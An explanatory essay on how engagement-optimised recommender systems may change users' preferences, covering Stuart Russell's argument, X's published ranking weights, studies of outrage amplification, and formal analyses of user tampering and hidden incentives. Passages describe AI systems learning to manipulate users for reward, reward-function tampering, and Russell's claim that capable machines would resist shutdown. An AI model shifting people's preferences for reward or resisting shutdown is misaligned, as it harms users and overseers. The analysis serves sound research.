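# How recommender algorithms influence human preferences, and the danger of giving machines the wrong objective

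## What is the claim that recommender systems change people?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a person sees, such as posts on a social network, videos in an app or products in an online shop. The largest ones select what billions of people read and watch, and the companies that run them mostly tune them to raise engagement, which is measured by behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook most students learn AI from, discussed these systems in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how people might keep control of intelligent machines. He wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" and not, as one would expect, to find things users already like.

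### A video app and one viewer

Suppose a video app is choosing what to recommend to a viewer who mostly watches cooking videos. The recommender's *objective* is the quantity that engineers built or trained it to maximize, such as the number of recommended videos she clicks on. Clicks matter to the company only because they tend to go along with things that are harder to count, such as whether she likes the app and will still be using it next year. Clicks are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone cares about, and proxies can mislead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes users who spend a lot of time on content of little long-term value to them and so unintentionally signal that they want more of it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study of the "For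 You" feed on X, where the algorithm treated outrage as a sign of interest and filled people's feeds accordingly.

A *preference* is what a person is disposed to choose or want. Russell uses the word more broadly. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he defined preferences as a ranking over all possible futures, parts of which a person may not know herself. He said, for example, that he had no idea whether he would like durian fruit. The viewer's taste for cooking videos is a small part of such a ranking, and so is her wish to be asleep by eleven. The app can't observe either directly. It could ask her, which would give it her *stated preferences*, or infer what she wants from what she does, which gives it her *revealed preferences*. Industry has mostly relied on inference. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), systems that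 drew on users' own ratings fell out of favour because they predicted behaviour less well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) says that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, and traces this regret to the assumption that what people do shows what they want. On this account, the assumption would be mistaken whatever a platform's commercial motives were.

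The rule by which the system picks its next video from what it has observed is its *policy*. Speaking on a podcast with Pomeroy, in *The promises and perils of AI*, Russell said that for the algorithm each person is simply a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand items the app showed her and whether she clicked on each. The policy turns that history into the next choice. In *reinforcement learning* the system acquires its policy by trial, learning which actions bring the most reward over time. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the standard form: the system learns the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, which one can write as

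r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here each r is the reward from one recommendation (1 for a click, 0 for none). The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later clicks get. If γ is 0, only the response to the current video matters and the system is *myopic*. If γ is close to 1, the system is *long-horizon*, because it optimises the total reward over many recommendations.

Suppose, for example, that our viewer clicks on a funny clip 30% of the time and on the first episode of a baking series only 20% of the time, but that once she has clicked on the first episode she will click on every later one. A myopic system shows her the clip. A system that maximizes her total clicks over the next five recommendations starts with the baking episode, because five clips bring 1.5 clicks on average, while starting with baking, and going back to clips if she ignores it, brings 1.96.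 Companies want this kind of foresight because they want to keep users engaged over the long term. Gai (2022), in *PrefRec*, notes that recommenders have become very good at raising immediate engagement but that long-term engagement remains hard to improve, and that many researchers see reinforcement learning as the promising route.

### How Russell gets from clicks to extremism

Russell makes the claim in a short passage of *Human Compatible*, most of which Murray reproduces in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Russell assumes that social media algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item she is shown. A system that can predict a user well can show her items she is likely to click on, which brings in more revenue. The user's mind is part of the system's environment, so a system that learns to alter its environment to get more reward will learn to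 alter that mind to make the user more predictable.

Russell also claims that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He allows that there may be articles that die-hard centrists reliably click on, but he finds it hard to imagine what they would be. Together with the earlier steps, this claim implies that feeds drive people towards the extremes. Russell lists the consequences as including the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. zdgroff (2021) quotes this list in order to question it in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*

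A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing, so the argument needs people who click often as well as predictably. It relies on the remark about extreme views for this, and the passage gives no figures to support that remark. Russell had softened the remark by the time of his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. The New Statesman (2021) quotes him as saying that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable". In the World Economic Forum interview he offered a version that avoids the problem, in which the best method is to show users a series of items that "turns them into somebody else", a person who clicks more readily on later recommendations.

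His later claims about politics were also more cautious than his earlier one about the end of NATO. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. When the podcast's other interviewer asked how AI drives polarisation, he replied that nobody outside the companies knows, because the companies keep the data to themselves. He told Pomeroy's listeners that the evidence he had seen was anecdotal or suggestive, not conclusive. He still said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, but added "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He thinks the polarisation is an unplanned by-product, which persists because a company is reluctant to change an algorithm that makes money.

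### Four claims in one argument

Russell's argument combines four claims: feeds affect people; they change people's preferences, not only their information or habits; the system's score rises when this happens; and the system has learned to make it happen. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and someone could reasonably accept the first few and reject the last.

The easiest claim to test is that feeds affect people. Viewing histories alone can't show this, because someone who has watched many extreme videos may have gone looking for them. A test needs to compare similar people under different feeds, and a clean way to do that is to assign the feeds at random, as researchers have done on real platforms. zdgroff sketched an experiment of this type, which would expose one group to a recommender and another to none, then put both in the same environment and check whether the first group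 had become more predictable.

A positive result would still not show what had changed. Our viewer now watches baking because she has found out the series exists, and she may open the app on the bus out of habit. Neither means that she wants anything new. zdgroff reads Russell as claiming, or at least heavily implying, that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same. To show that, an experimenter would have to give people the same options and information and find that they now choose differently, preferably some time after the feed has stopped. Asking people what they want, as well as watching what they do, would help to distinguish a new taste from a habit.

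Ozzie Gooen, replying in the same thread, thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked which side a division over abortion would fall on. He has a point, because someone who has watched forty videos on abortion will have picked up some facts, probably some falsehoods and possibly some values, and it is hard to design a test that separates these cleanly. The distinction is still useful, though, since the baking series falls plainly on one side of it.

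Click logs are a poor guide to whether a recommender system has changed its users, even for the companies that hold them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes what happens when a system learns repeatedly from its users' behaviour. If its predictions improve, the system may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have trained them to behave in ways that raise its score. The improvement looks the same in all three cases.

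A recommender system has an *incentive* to change its users if doing so would raise its score, whether or not it ever learns to do it. We can work out much of this by reasoning from the system's objective and the length of time over which it counts its rewards. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) argue that training over a long horizon gives a system a direct incentive to shift its users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The size of the incentive has to be measured, because it depends on how far content can change people's preferences and how much more they click afterwards. zdgroff suspected that for the algorithms of 2021 the gain would be too small to distinguish from noise, and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they would already click on.

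The claim that real systems have learned to change their users needs the most evidence, because a simpler explanation predicts much the same feed. A commenter called reallyeli argued to zdgroff that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may well then grow more radical and click on more of it. In that case the feed changes people, perhaps including their preferences, even though no system has learned that changing them leads to more clicks.

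To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli proposed imagining that extreme content did *not* make people more predictable, and asking whether training would still select a model that recommended it. reallyeli guessed that it would, because such content gets clicks immediately. A practical test would let the system choose between an item that many people are likely to click on and one that fewer will click on but that polarises those who do. A system that kept choosing the polarising item because of the later clicks would be giving up immediate reward to change the user. reallyeli did not know whether such an item exists naturally, and running the test would require access to the system.

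Commenters in the same thread also discussed whether an algorithm could radicalise people "intentionally". One of them, SamClarke, answered that intention doesn't matter if changing users is a good strategy for doing well in training. That seems right, and reallyeli agreed to drop the word but kept the underlying question of whether the effect on users helps explain why training selected this model over others.

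There is little published evidence that recommender systems learn to manipulate people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says only that manipulative behaviours are learnable and may have been learned in real systems. It adds that a company repeatedly retrains and adjusts its models, and if it keeps the most profitable versions, this selection may favour long-term influence over users even though each model optimises only a short-term metric. So the evidence would have to cover how a company selects its models as well as what each one optimises. Russell asserts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that these algorithms will learn to manipulate people, and cites a 2019 *WIRED* article that he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. According to the summary in *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), from CHAI,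 the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, the article argues for something like clinical trials of feed algorithms before companies release them to billions of people. Trials like these would be needed to find out whether the algorithms do learn to manipulate people.

### From "a few lines of code" to a more capable machine

Russell remarks that all this was not bad for "a few lines of code", and asks what a really intelligent algorithm could do. Today's feed algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds", he said in the Reith Lectures, as quoted in Computing's *Social media*. An algorithm that understood human psychology could manipulate people far more effectively, which is why he told Pomeroy's podcast that the better the AI, the worse the outcome. He argues that almost all AI systems pursue a *fixed objective*, which the machine treats as complete and certain, and that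 people are very unlikely to write down everything they care about. A feed algorithm with a bad objective cannot protect itself, though Russell jokes that corporations do this for it. A sufficiently capable machine, on his account, would gather resources and resist interference, including attempts to switch it off, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) also reports. Elon Musk called this long-run danger "summoning the demon". Russell uses the feed as an illustration, and the case for the danger does not strictly depend on it. If no recommender had ever learned to change anyone, he would lose his most familiar example, but people would find it just as hard to write down what they want.

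## How do platforms decide what a feed maximises?

A company that runs a feed has broad aims, such as earning advertising revenue and keeping people happy enough to come back. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, these aims are of little use to an algorithm choosing what to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to connect such a small choice to its long-term effects. Clicks and likes are far more convenient because the system finds out almost at once whether the user responded to a post. So engineers choose which responses to include and how much each one counts, and the system ranks posts by the weighted total of the responses it predicts.

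### How a post gets its place

According to the notes that X, formerly Twitter, released with its ranking code in January 2026, the system first gathers candidates, which are posts it might show a user. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a machine-learning model finds the rest by searching everyone else's posts. If a baker posts a photograph of a loaf, it can reach the baker's followers by the first route, but a stranger will see it only if the search picks it out.

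A second model, called Phoenix and based on the design of X's chatbot Grok, then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, such as by liking it, replying to it or reposting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is a number for how much that response is worth, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ might be the probability of a like and w₁ the weight on likes. Filters remove some posts, and the feed shows the rest roughly in order of score. The order matters because most people never reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

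Call the photograph post A, and suppose that one user has a 0.10 chance of liking it and a 0.01 chance of replying. Post B is a rant about people who photograph their bread. She has only a 0.03 chance of liking the rant, but a 0.05 chance of replying to it. If likes and replies have equal weights, post A wins by 0.11 to 0.08. If a reply counts for ten times as much as a like, the scores are:

A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20

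B: (1 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.53

The rant now goes first because someone at the company chose the number ten. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, and they may be perfectly accurate.

Every probability in this formula is for a user's response to the post being shown. A feed that ranks by the formula alone therefore optimises only for immediate responses, although the company may consider next month's clicks when it chooses the weights.

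### What YouTube, TikTok and Facebook count

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, this made clickbait thumbnails ubiquitous, so YouTube switched to expected watch time, which is how long its model predicts someone will watch a video if YouTube recommends it. A video that the person ignores counts as zero minutes. Suppose 20% of people click on a video with a lurid thumbnail and stop watching after a minute, while 5% click on one with a plainer thumbnail and watch for ten minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but the second ranks higher on expected watch time because it averages 0.5 minutes per recommendation, compared with 0.2 for the first.

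This was probably an improvement, but watch time is still a proxy. Ten minutes count the same whether the viewer was learning to make pastry or was too tired to put down her phone.

The choice of objective also affects what people make. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time, and its documentation says watching a video to the end is a strong signal. Videos under 15 seconds still dominated the app after TikTok dropped its limit on length. The essay suggests this may be because people are more likely to finish a short video, which would give creators who want an audience a reason to make them.

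Facebook called its 2018 change "meaningful social interactions". The name suggests conversations that people are glad to have had, but the essay describes the measure as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The formula has no term for whether anyone enjoyed the conversation, so a long quarrel between cousins about vaccines might score well, as news of a birth does.

Facebook has kept its exact formula private, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that drew on internal documents and interviews with employees. It describes a system that gives each post points, and says the company changed how much weight it gave to emojis, videos and subject matter over the years. Meta, Facebook's owner, says in *Ranking and content* that the goal is to show people posts "that you find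 valuable". Engineers can't put that goal directly into the formula, so they have to pick responses they can count and treat them as signs that a person found something valuable.

### The weights X has published

Outsiders can look at X's choices more directly. Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023, in a repository called *the algorithm*. The code lacked key parameters, but Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in an accompanying file. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. Platforms adjust such numbers often, and Twitter had already updated the file by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* appeared.

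In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish a new version of the code and another every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A much larger release followed on 13 August. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* says that it included the parameters X uses to weigh different signals. X held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because publishing them might help people evade detection. Outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix themselves before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026).

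The first column of figures below comes from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. The second comes from Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which covers a release from around the end of November 2026. Mick is an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted response | August 2026 | Around the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
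| Reply | 5 | 20, if the two people follow each other |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | −55.72 |
| Block | −31 | −31.2 |
| Mute | −59 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The August weights make a reply worth ten likes, the ratio that put the rant above the loaf. The later figures are one user's reading of a large body of code, and nobody seems to have checked them, but they are consistent with the August ones. Mick gives −43.2 as the August weight on "not interested", and his figures for blocks, mutes and reports are almost the same as Business Today's.

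The weights show how X trades one response against another, but not which posts do well, because that also depends on the probabilities the model predicts for real users. Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, questions whether releasing part of the code will clarify anything, since Grok's role in choosing posts is uncertain. Together, the release and outside testing partly address this concern, but users still can't work out why a particular post came first in their feed.

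X also keeps changing what it measures. In October 2026 Musk announced one model to predict more accurately how long people will view a post and another to find posts that they will read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* is more cautious, because X has not said how much weight the new predictions will have or whether every user's feed now includes them. It also points out that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can. X would then have the same problem with reading time that YouTube has with watch time.

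### Dislikes, demotions and ratings

These feeds do more than maximise engagement. X's formula subtracts points from a post for reports and blocks, even though these are responses to the post just as likes are. The penalties can be large. On the later weights, a 10% chance of a like adds about 0.07 to a post's score, and a chance of about 1 in 790 that the user will press "not interested" would cancel that gain.

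Platforms such as Facebook also place posts lower in people's feeds if they judge them harmful or of poor quality. Even a small demotion can greatly reduce a post's reach, because when fewer people see it, fewer can pass it on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay illustrates this with a simulated social network, in which a post reached most users when the platform left it alone. Reducing each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% made little difference, but reducing it by 20% cut the post's reach tenfold. The essay notes that the exact numbers depend on the simulation.

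X now has labels for posts that push people to reply, and according to its notes, predicted replies do not count towards a labelled post's score. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was in force, because the setting that turns it on was not in the public code. If it is, X has noticed that people write posts to suit its scoring formula and is trying to stop rewarding them for it.

A platform can also ask people what they think of an item. Netflix originally ranked films by the rating, from one to five, that it predicted a user would give them, and in 2006 it based a $1 million competition on this measure. Netflix has since moved to a more complex approach.

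According to the essay, calculating engagement may be only a small part of a platform's code, but it is still the core of how a feed works. That seems a fair description of X. The penalties matter, but most depend on the user actively complaining. If someone hates a post and replies to argue with it, without pressing any of the other buttons, her reply leads the system to predict more replies from her.

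### What users say about the posts they get

Researchers can find out what a proxy misses by asking people about the posts it selected. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, comparing its engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a striking result afterwards.

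Twitter's algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. This is direct evidence of a gap, at least in politics, between what a real feed maximised and what its users said they wanted. It doesn't show that users disliked the algorithm's selections on other topics, such as cooking or football.

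Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. The feed would then contain less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it might also show people more of the views they already held. Someone who thinks that people ought to meet opposing views may therefore not want a feed to follow stated preferences completely.

Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues looked at a broader kind of mismatch in the Stanford-led study of outrage on X mentioned earlier, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026. They gave 715 American adults who used X a questionnaire on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism. According to NDTV, a browser extension then collected posts from each person's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they have chosen, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm fills. They used an AI model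 to classify the values each post expressed.

Posts in the Following feeds generally matched users' values. In the For You feeds, the algorithm was more likely to amplify a post if it clashed with what the user cared about. It tended to favour posts about order, tradition and following rules, and to show fewer posts about caring for others and protecting the environment.

The researchers then looked at what people had done over 24 hours. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they often replied to posts that conflicted with those values, to argue or complain. These details suggest that users are more likely to *reply* to content they disagree with, which is a narrower finding than Stanford HAI's summary that they are more likely to engage with it.

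Replies are also rare. Epstein puts them at under 7% of interactions, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, and argues that the algorithm gives them far more weight than likes. The published weights show how much difference this could make. Suppose a user's last hundred interactions were 7 replies and 93 likes. The replies would make up about 43% of the points under the August 2026 weights, where a reply is worth ten likes, and about 80% under the weights Allen found in 2023.

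This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test whether replies caused the mismatch, because they observed people's normal feeds without changing the algorithm. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and the researchers are not sure why. Democrats may reply more to posts they disagree with, or X may have more right-wing posts to show them. NDTV also reports that posts popular across the platform tended to fit Republican values better. If so, an algorithm that showed everyone popular posts would produce some of the same pattern without learning from anyone's replies.

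Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has given some support to the explanation based on replies. In a post in August 2026, he wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait. The month before, X had responded by making the reply prediction count 15 times as much for posts by friends. Because posts compete for places in a feed, the change moves friends' posts above ragebait from strangers. Bier claimed that this had greatly reduced the problem, but Engadget's reporter disagreed, based on their own feed.

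Another reason to be careful with the study is that people may want to read posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares about the environment may want to know what the coal lobby is saying, and may even enjoy arguing with it. Milli and colleagues avoid this problem by asking people about the tweets themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which users chose how much weight a feed should give to different values. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-based ones, as one would expect if engagement and values are distinct.

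### Why people spend time on things they don't value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, whose paper on users' regret came up earlier, model how people's behaviour can diverge from what they want. Their model uses psychology's distinction between system 1, which is fast and impulsive, and system 2, which deliberates. Shirali uses a more general version, in which system 2 decides whether to start on something and system 1 determines how long the person then continues. In the special case that matches Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the person has the same chance α of stopping at each step, and so continues for 1/α steps on average.

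Suppose the viewer from the video app has a 5% chance of stopping after each funny clip, so that once she starts, she watches 20 on average. Her chance of stopping after each baking video is 20%, so she watches about five. Suppose too that she gets more out of the five baking videos than out of the 20 clips. The app still shows her clips, because it has an accurate record of how much she watched but no record of how much she valued it.

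The app would do no harm here if the time she spent were proportional to the value she got. Shirali notes that maximising engagement would then also give users what they want. Much of the disagreement about engagement is therefore about how often, and for whom, time spent is not proportional to value. The model doesn't answer that question. It shows only that when the two are not proportional, collecting more of the same data will not reveal the problem to a system that learns from time spent.

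She could try to correct the app by refusing to start the clips. Since the clips keep her watching four times as long, she would have to refuse more than three quarters of them before baking became the better choice for the app. Each refusal also means missing a clip she would have somewhat enjoyed. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and calls the necessary foresight the "burden of alignment". A user with less foresight ends up going along with the app's objective. Correcting the app is harder still because some other users really do prefer the clips, and the app has to work out which kind of user she is.

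A user may also want different things at different times. One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but loves a singer whose songs are too distracting to work to. Those songs keep him listening longer, so the platform has a reason to play them while he works. The same recommendation would be right in the evening, when he wants to relax. A single record of how long he listened doesn't distinguish the two occasions.

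The model of impulsive use doesn't explain everything in the studies of Twitter and X. Someone who writes a careful reply to a post she thinks is wrong isn't necessarily acting on impulse, and may be glad afterwards that she wrote it. The system's mistake is treating her reply as a sign that she wants similar posts. Solving the problem of impulsive use would not correct this mistake, since a user with perfect self-control could still fill her feed with posts she objects to by replying to them.

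In Shirali's model, the user's interests stay fixed throughout a session. The app gains by learning which videos will hold her attention, and it can serve her badly without changing her tastes.

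## Why would a system rewarded for engagement gain from changing its users?

People's tastes change partly because of what they watch, so an app rewarded for clicks may gain by showing a viewer something today that changes her tastes and makes her click more next week. If her tastes never changed, the app could get more clicks only by appealing better to the tastes she already had. Whether changing her tastes increases the app's reward depends on how many clicks it gives up now, how many it gains later and how far ahead it counts them.

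### The supermarket loaf

Researchers usually model the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a standard description of choices made in sequence. Here, the *state* at each step is the app's record of what it has shown the viewer and what she did. The system takes an *action* by recommending a video, and receives a *reward* if she clicks. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, and the discount factor γ weights later rewards as before.

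Imagine that the app can offer our viewer two kinds of video. She clicks on videos about baking bread 40% of the time. She would click on "What Supermarkets Put in Your Loaf" only 10% of the time, but the title alone unsettles her, and from then on she clicks on bread-baking videos 70% of the time. The app can show her baking videos throughout, or it can show her the loaf video once and baking videos from then on. Her expected clicks are:

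| Number of recommendations | Baking videos only | Loaf video first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

The loaf video costs 0.3 clicks at the start and brings in an extra 0.3 at every later step, so it breaks even at the second recommendation and wins from the third. If the recommendations never end, the totals depend on γ:

baking only: 0.4 / (1 − γ)

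loaf first: 0.1 + 0.7γ / (1 − γ)

The loaf video wins once γ is above 0.5. A myopic system, with γ at 0, compares 0.4 with 0.1 and never chooses it.

More generally, let c be the clicks the system loses at the start and g the extra clicks it gets from each later recommendation. Changing the user benefits the system over n recommendations if g(n − 1) is greater than c, and over an endless series if γ is greater than c / (c + g). When c is small compared with g, even a system that gives later clicks little weight gains from the change. If the viewer were as likely to click on the loaf video as on a baking video, c would be zero, and any lasting rise in her later clicks would make the loaf video the better choice for a system that gave those clicks any weight.

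The sums are the same whether she learned something true about supermarket bread from the title, was frightened by it, or came to love baking, and whether or not she is glad of the change. A system can therefore have an incentive to change users in many ways that nobody would call manipulation.

### The path through a person's interests

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use a *causal influence diagram* to work out where this incentive comes from. Arrows in such a diagram show which variables affect which others, and the variables include the system's decisions and rewards. A simple diagram of recommendation would have an arrow from each recommendation to the next state, which records whether the user clicked, and another from that state to the reward.

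In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so the system has the same record of each. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the system recommends an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to read it. The diagram therefore needs another variable for the interests that the record doesn't capture.

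These hidden interests affect what a user clicks on next. Kasirzadeh and Evans add an arrow in the other direction too, from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what interests them. The diagram then contains this path:

recommendation → hidden interests → later clicks → reward

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the variable lies on a path from one of its decisions to its reward, so that the decision can alter its expected reward through that variable. Kasirzadeh and Evans take the term from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Having this incentive doesn't imply that any particular change to the variable would help. A system has an *instrumental goal* only if it can bring about some change in the variable and that change would raise its expected reward. The viewer's interest in bread meets both conditions if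 the system plans far enough ahead. If the loaf video had put her off bread, the path would still exist, but the app would have no reason to show her the video.

The system doesn't need a concept of a person for any of this. Feed designers generally don't try to estimate hidden interests explicitly, according to Kasirzadeh and Evans, and the system works from recorded behaviour. It would be enough for the system to detect that more clicks tend to follow when it shows the loaf video early.

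Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering* *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some point. They say a system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. In the bread example, a long-horizon system shows the loaf video first. If it had been trained in a world where the title had no effect on anyone, it would show baking videos from the start, so by this definition it exploits user tampering.

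Anyone can run this comparison in a simulation by switching off the recommender's influence on users and training it again. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that their simulated recommender exploited tampering. A company can't switch off the effect of its videos on real people, so it would have to estimate what policy its recommender would have learned without that effect.

The definition of exploiting also seems too broad. Suppose the loaf video instead makes the viewer more interested in *other videos about food scares*, raising her chance of clicking on one from 10% to 50%. A myopic system that happened to show her one such video would then show her more, because she would have only a 40% chance of clicking on a baking video. In a world without influence, it would go back to baking. Because the policies differ, the myopic system counts as exploiting tampering, even though it never gives up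 a click now for later ones. reallyeli explained political feeds this way. To distinguish such a system from one that has learned to change people to get more clicks later, one could also compare the system in question with a myopic one trained on the same users, and look for recommendations that make sense only because of what comes later.

The word "tampering" can also mislead. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a system that gave someone an accurate belief to get more clicks would count as tampering. The definitions help identify where an incentive exists, but they don't determine whether the user has grounds for complaint.

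### Why it is not tampering with the reward

AI safety researchers also use the word "tampering" in *reward-function tampering*, where a machine changes how its own reward is calculated. The reward depends on an adjustable estimate of what the machine's designers want. Nothing the machine does changes what they want, but it can alter the estimate so that easy outcomes score highly. A cleaning robot might do this by changing its setting for how much dust counts as dirty.

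Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a feed that changes its users only superficially resembles this case, even though a user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward. A click earns a reward of 1 both before and after the viewer sees the loaf video. The video changes the chance that she clicks, which is part of the transition function, the description of how the world responds to the system. They therefore class user tampering as *transition tampering*, a change to the environment, which includes the viewer just as the robot's environment includes the floor it cleans.

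Because of this distinction, Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that designers can't simply apply several proposed remedies for reward-function tampering to feeds. Those remedies assume that the hidden quantity the designers care about doesn't affect what the machine observes next. A recommender can't meet this condition because its users' interests affect their clicks, which it relies on to choose what to show them.

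### Present, revealed and pursued

A system can benefit from changing its users and still never learn to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for the stages in between. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender's inputs include its users. The shift need not be bad. For example, an effective collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it brake and don't crash.

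A recommender whose designers measure it by how accurately it predicts clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. To get more predictable users, it can change what its existing users like or drive some of them away, as when a news site that runs inflammatory stories keeps its angriest readers and loses the moderate ones. Someone who looked only at the site's average reader would see extremism rising, although no individual reader had changed.

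Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

Small details of the measure can determine whether an incentive exists. Suppose a platform has two users, one who clicks on 70% of recommendations and one who clicks on 30%. If its engineers measure clicks per recommendation, driving away the second user raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7. If they measure total clicks, losing that user lowers the score.

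Myopic training can hide an incentive without removing it. Suppose the app's engineers care about clicks over a whole month but train the model only on the response to each video. Showing the loaf video would improve the month's figures, but the training doesn't reward the model for the later clicks. This protection is easy to lose. Krueger and colleagues consider *population-based training*, which trains several models side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. Each model may be myopic, but the process selects among them by how well they perform after their earlier choices have had time to affect users. In their experiments, adding this outer process could reveal the incentive without changing the performance measure.

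A company that tests versions of its feed and keeps the most profitable ones does something similar by hand. A three-week experiment measures any rise in engagement during that time, including rises that come from changes in the users. We therefore can't tell from X's published formula whether X's choice of weights has favoured such changes.

Even when training reveals an incentive to change users, a system may not act on it. It may have too little data to learn which recommendations change people, or it may gain much more reward from other improvements. So when a system doesn't change its users, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the incentive, lacks the ability, or just needs more training.

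### Systems that count later rewards

A deployed recommender could have learned the bread strategy only if its recommendations affect what users do later, its training takes that later behaviour into account, and it has tried the strategy often enough to learn from the result. Facebook and YouTube have both described systems that meet at least some of these conditions.

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning platform that Facebook built and used to decide which notifications to send. Facebook had previously scored notifications with a weighted sum of predicted responses, much like the formula that X uses for posts, but this method missed effects that appeared long after the decision to send. For certain types of notification, Facebook replaced the weighted sum with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the total discounted reward that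 will follow each available action. Here the actions are sending the notification and dropping it, and the system sends it if the estimate for sending is higher by a large enough margin. The rewards come from interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The paper reports a significant rise in activity. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data.

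This is a long-horizon system in real use, but it only decides whether to interrupt someone. If it changes people, it most likely gives them a habit of checking Facebook. The posts themselves would be a more direct route to political extremism. Some people might mind the habit more than a new taste in videos, but such a habit is weak support for Russell's claim about what people come to want.

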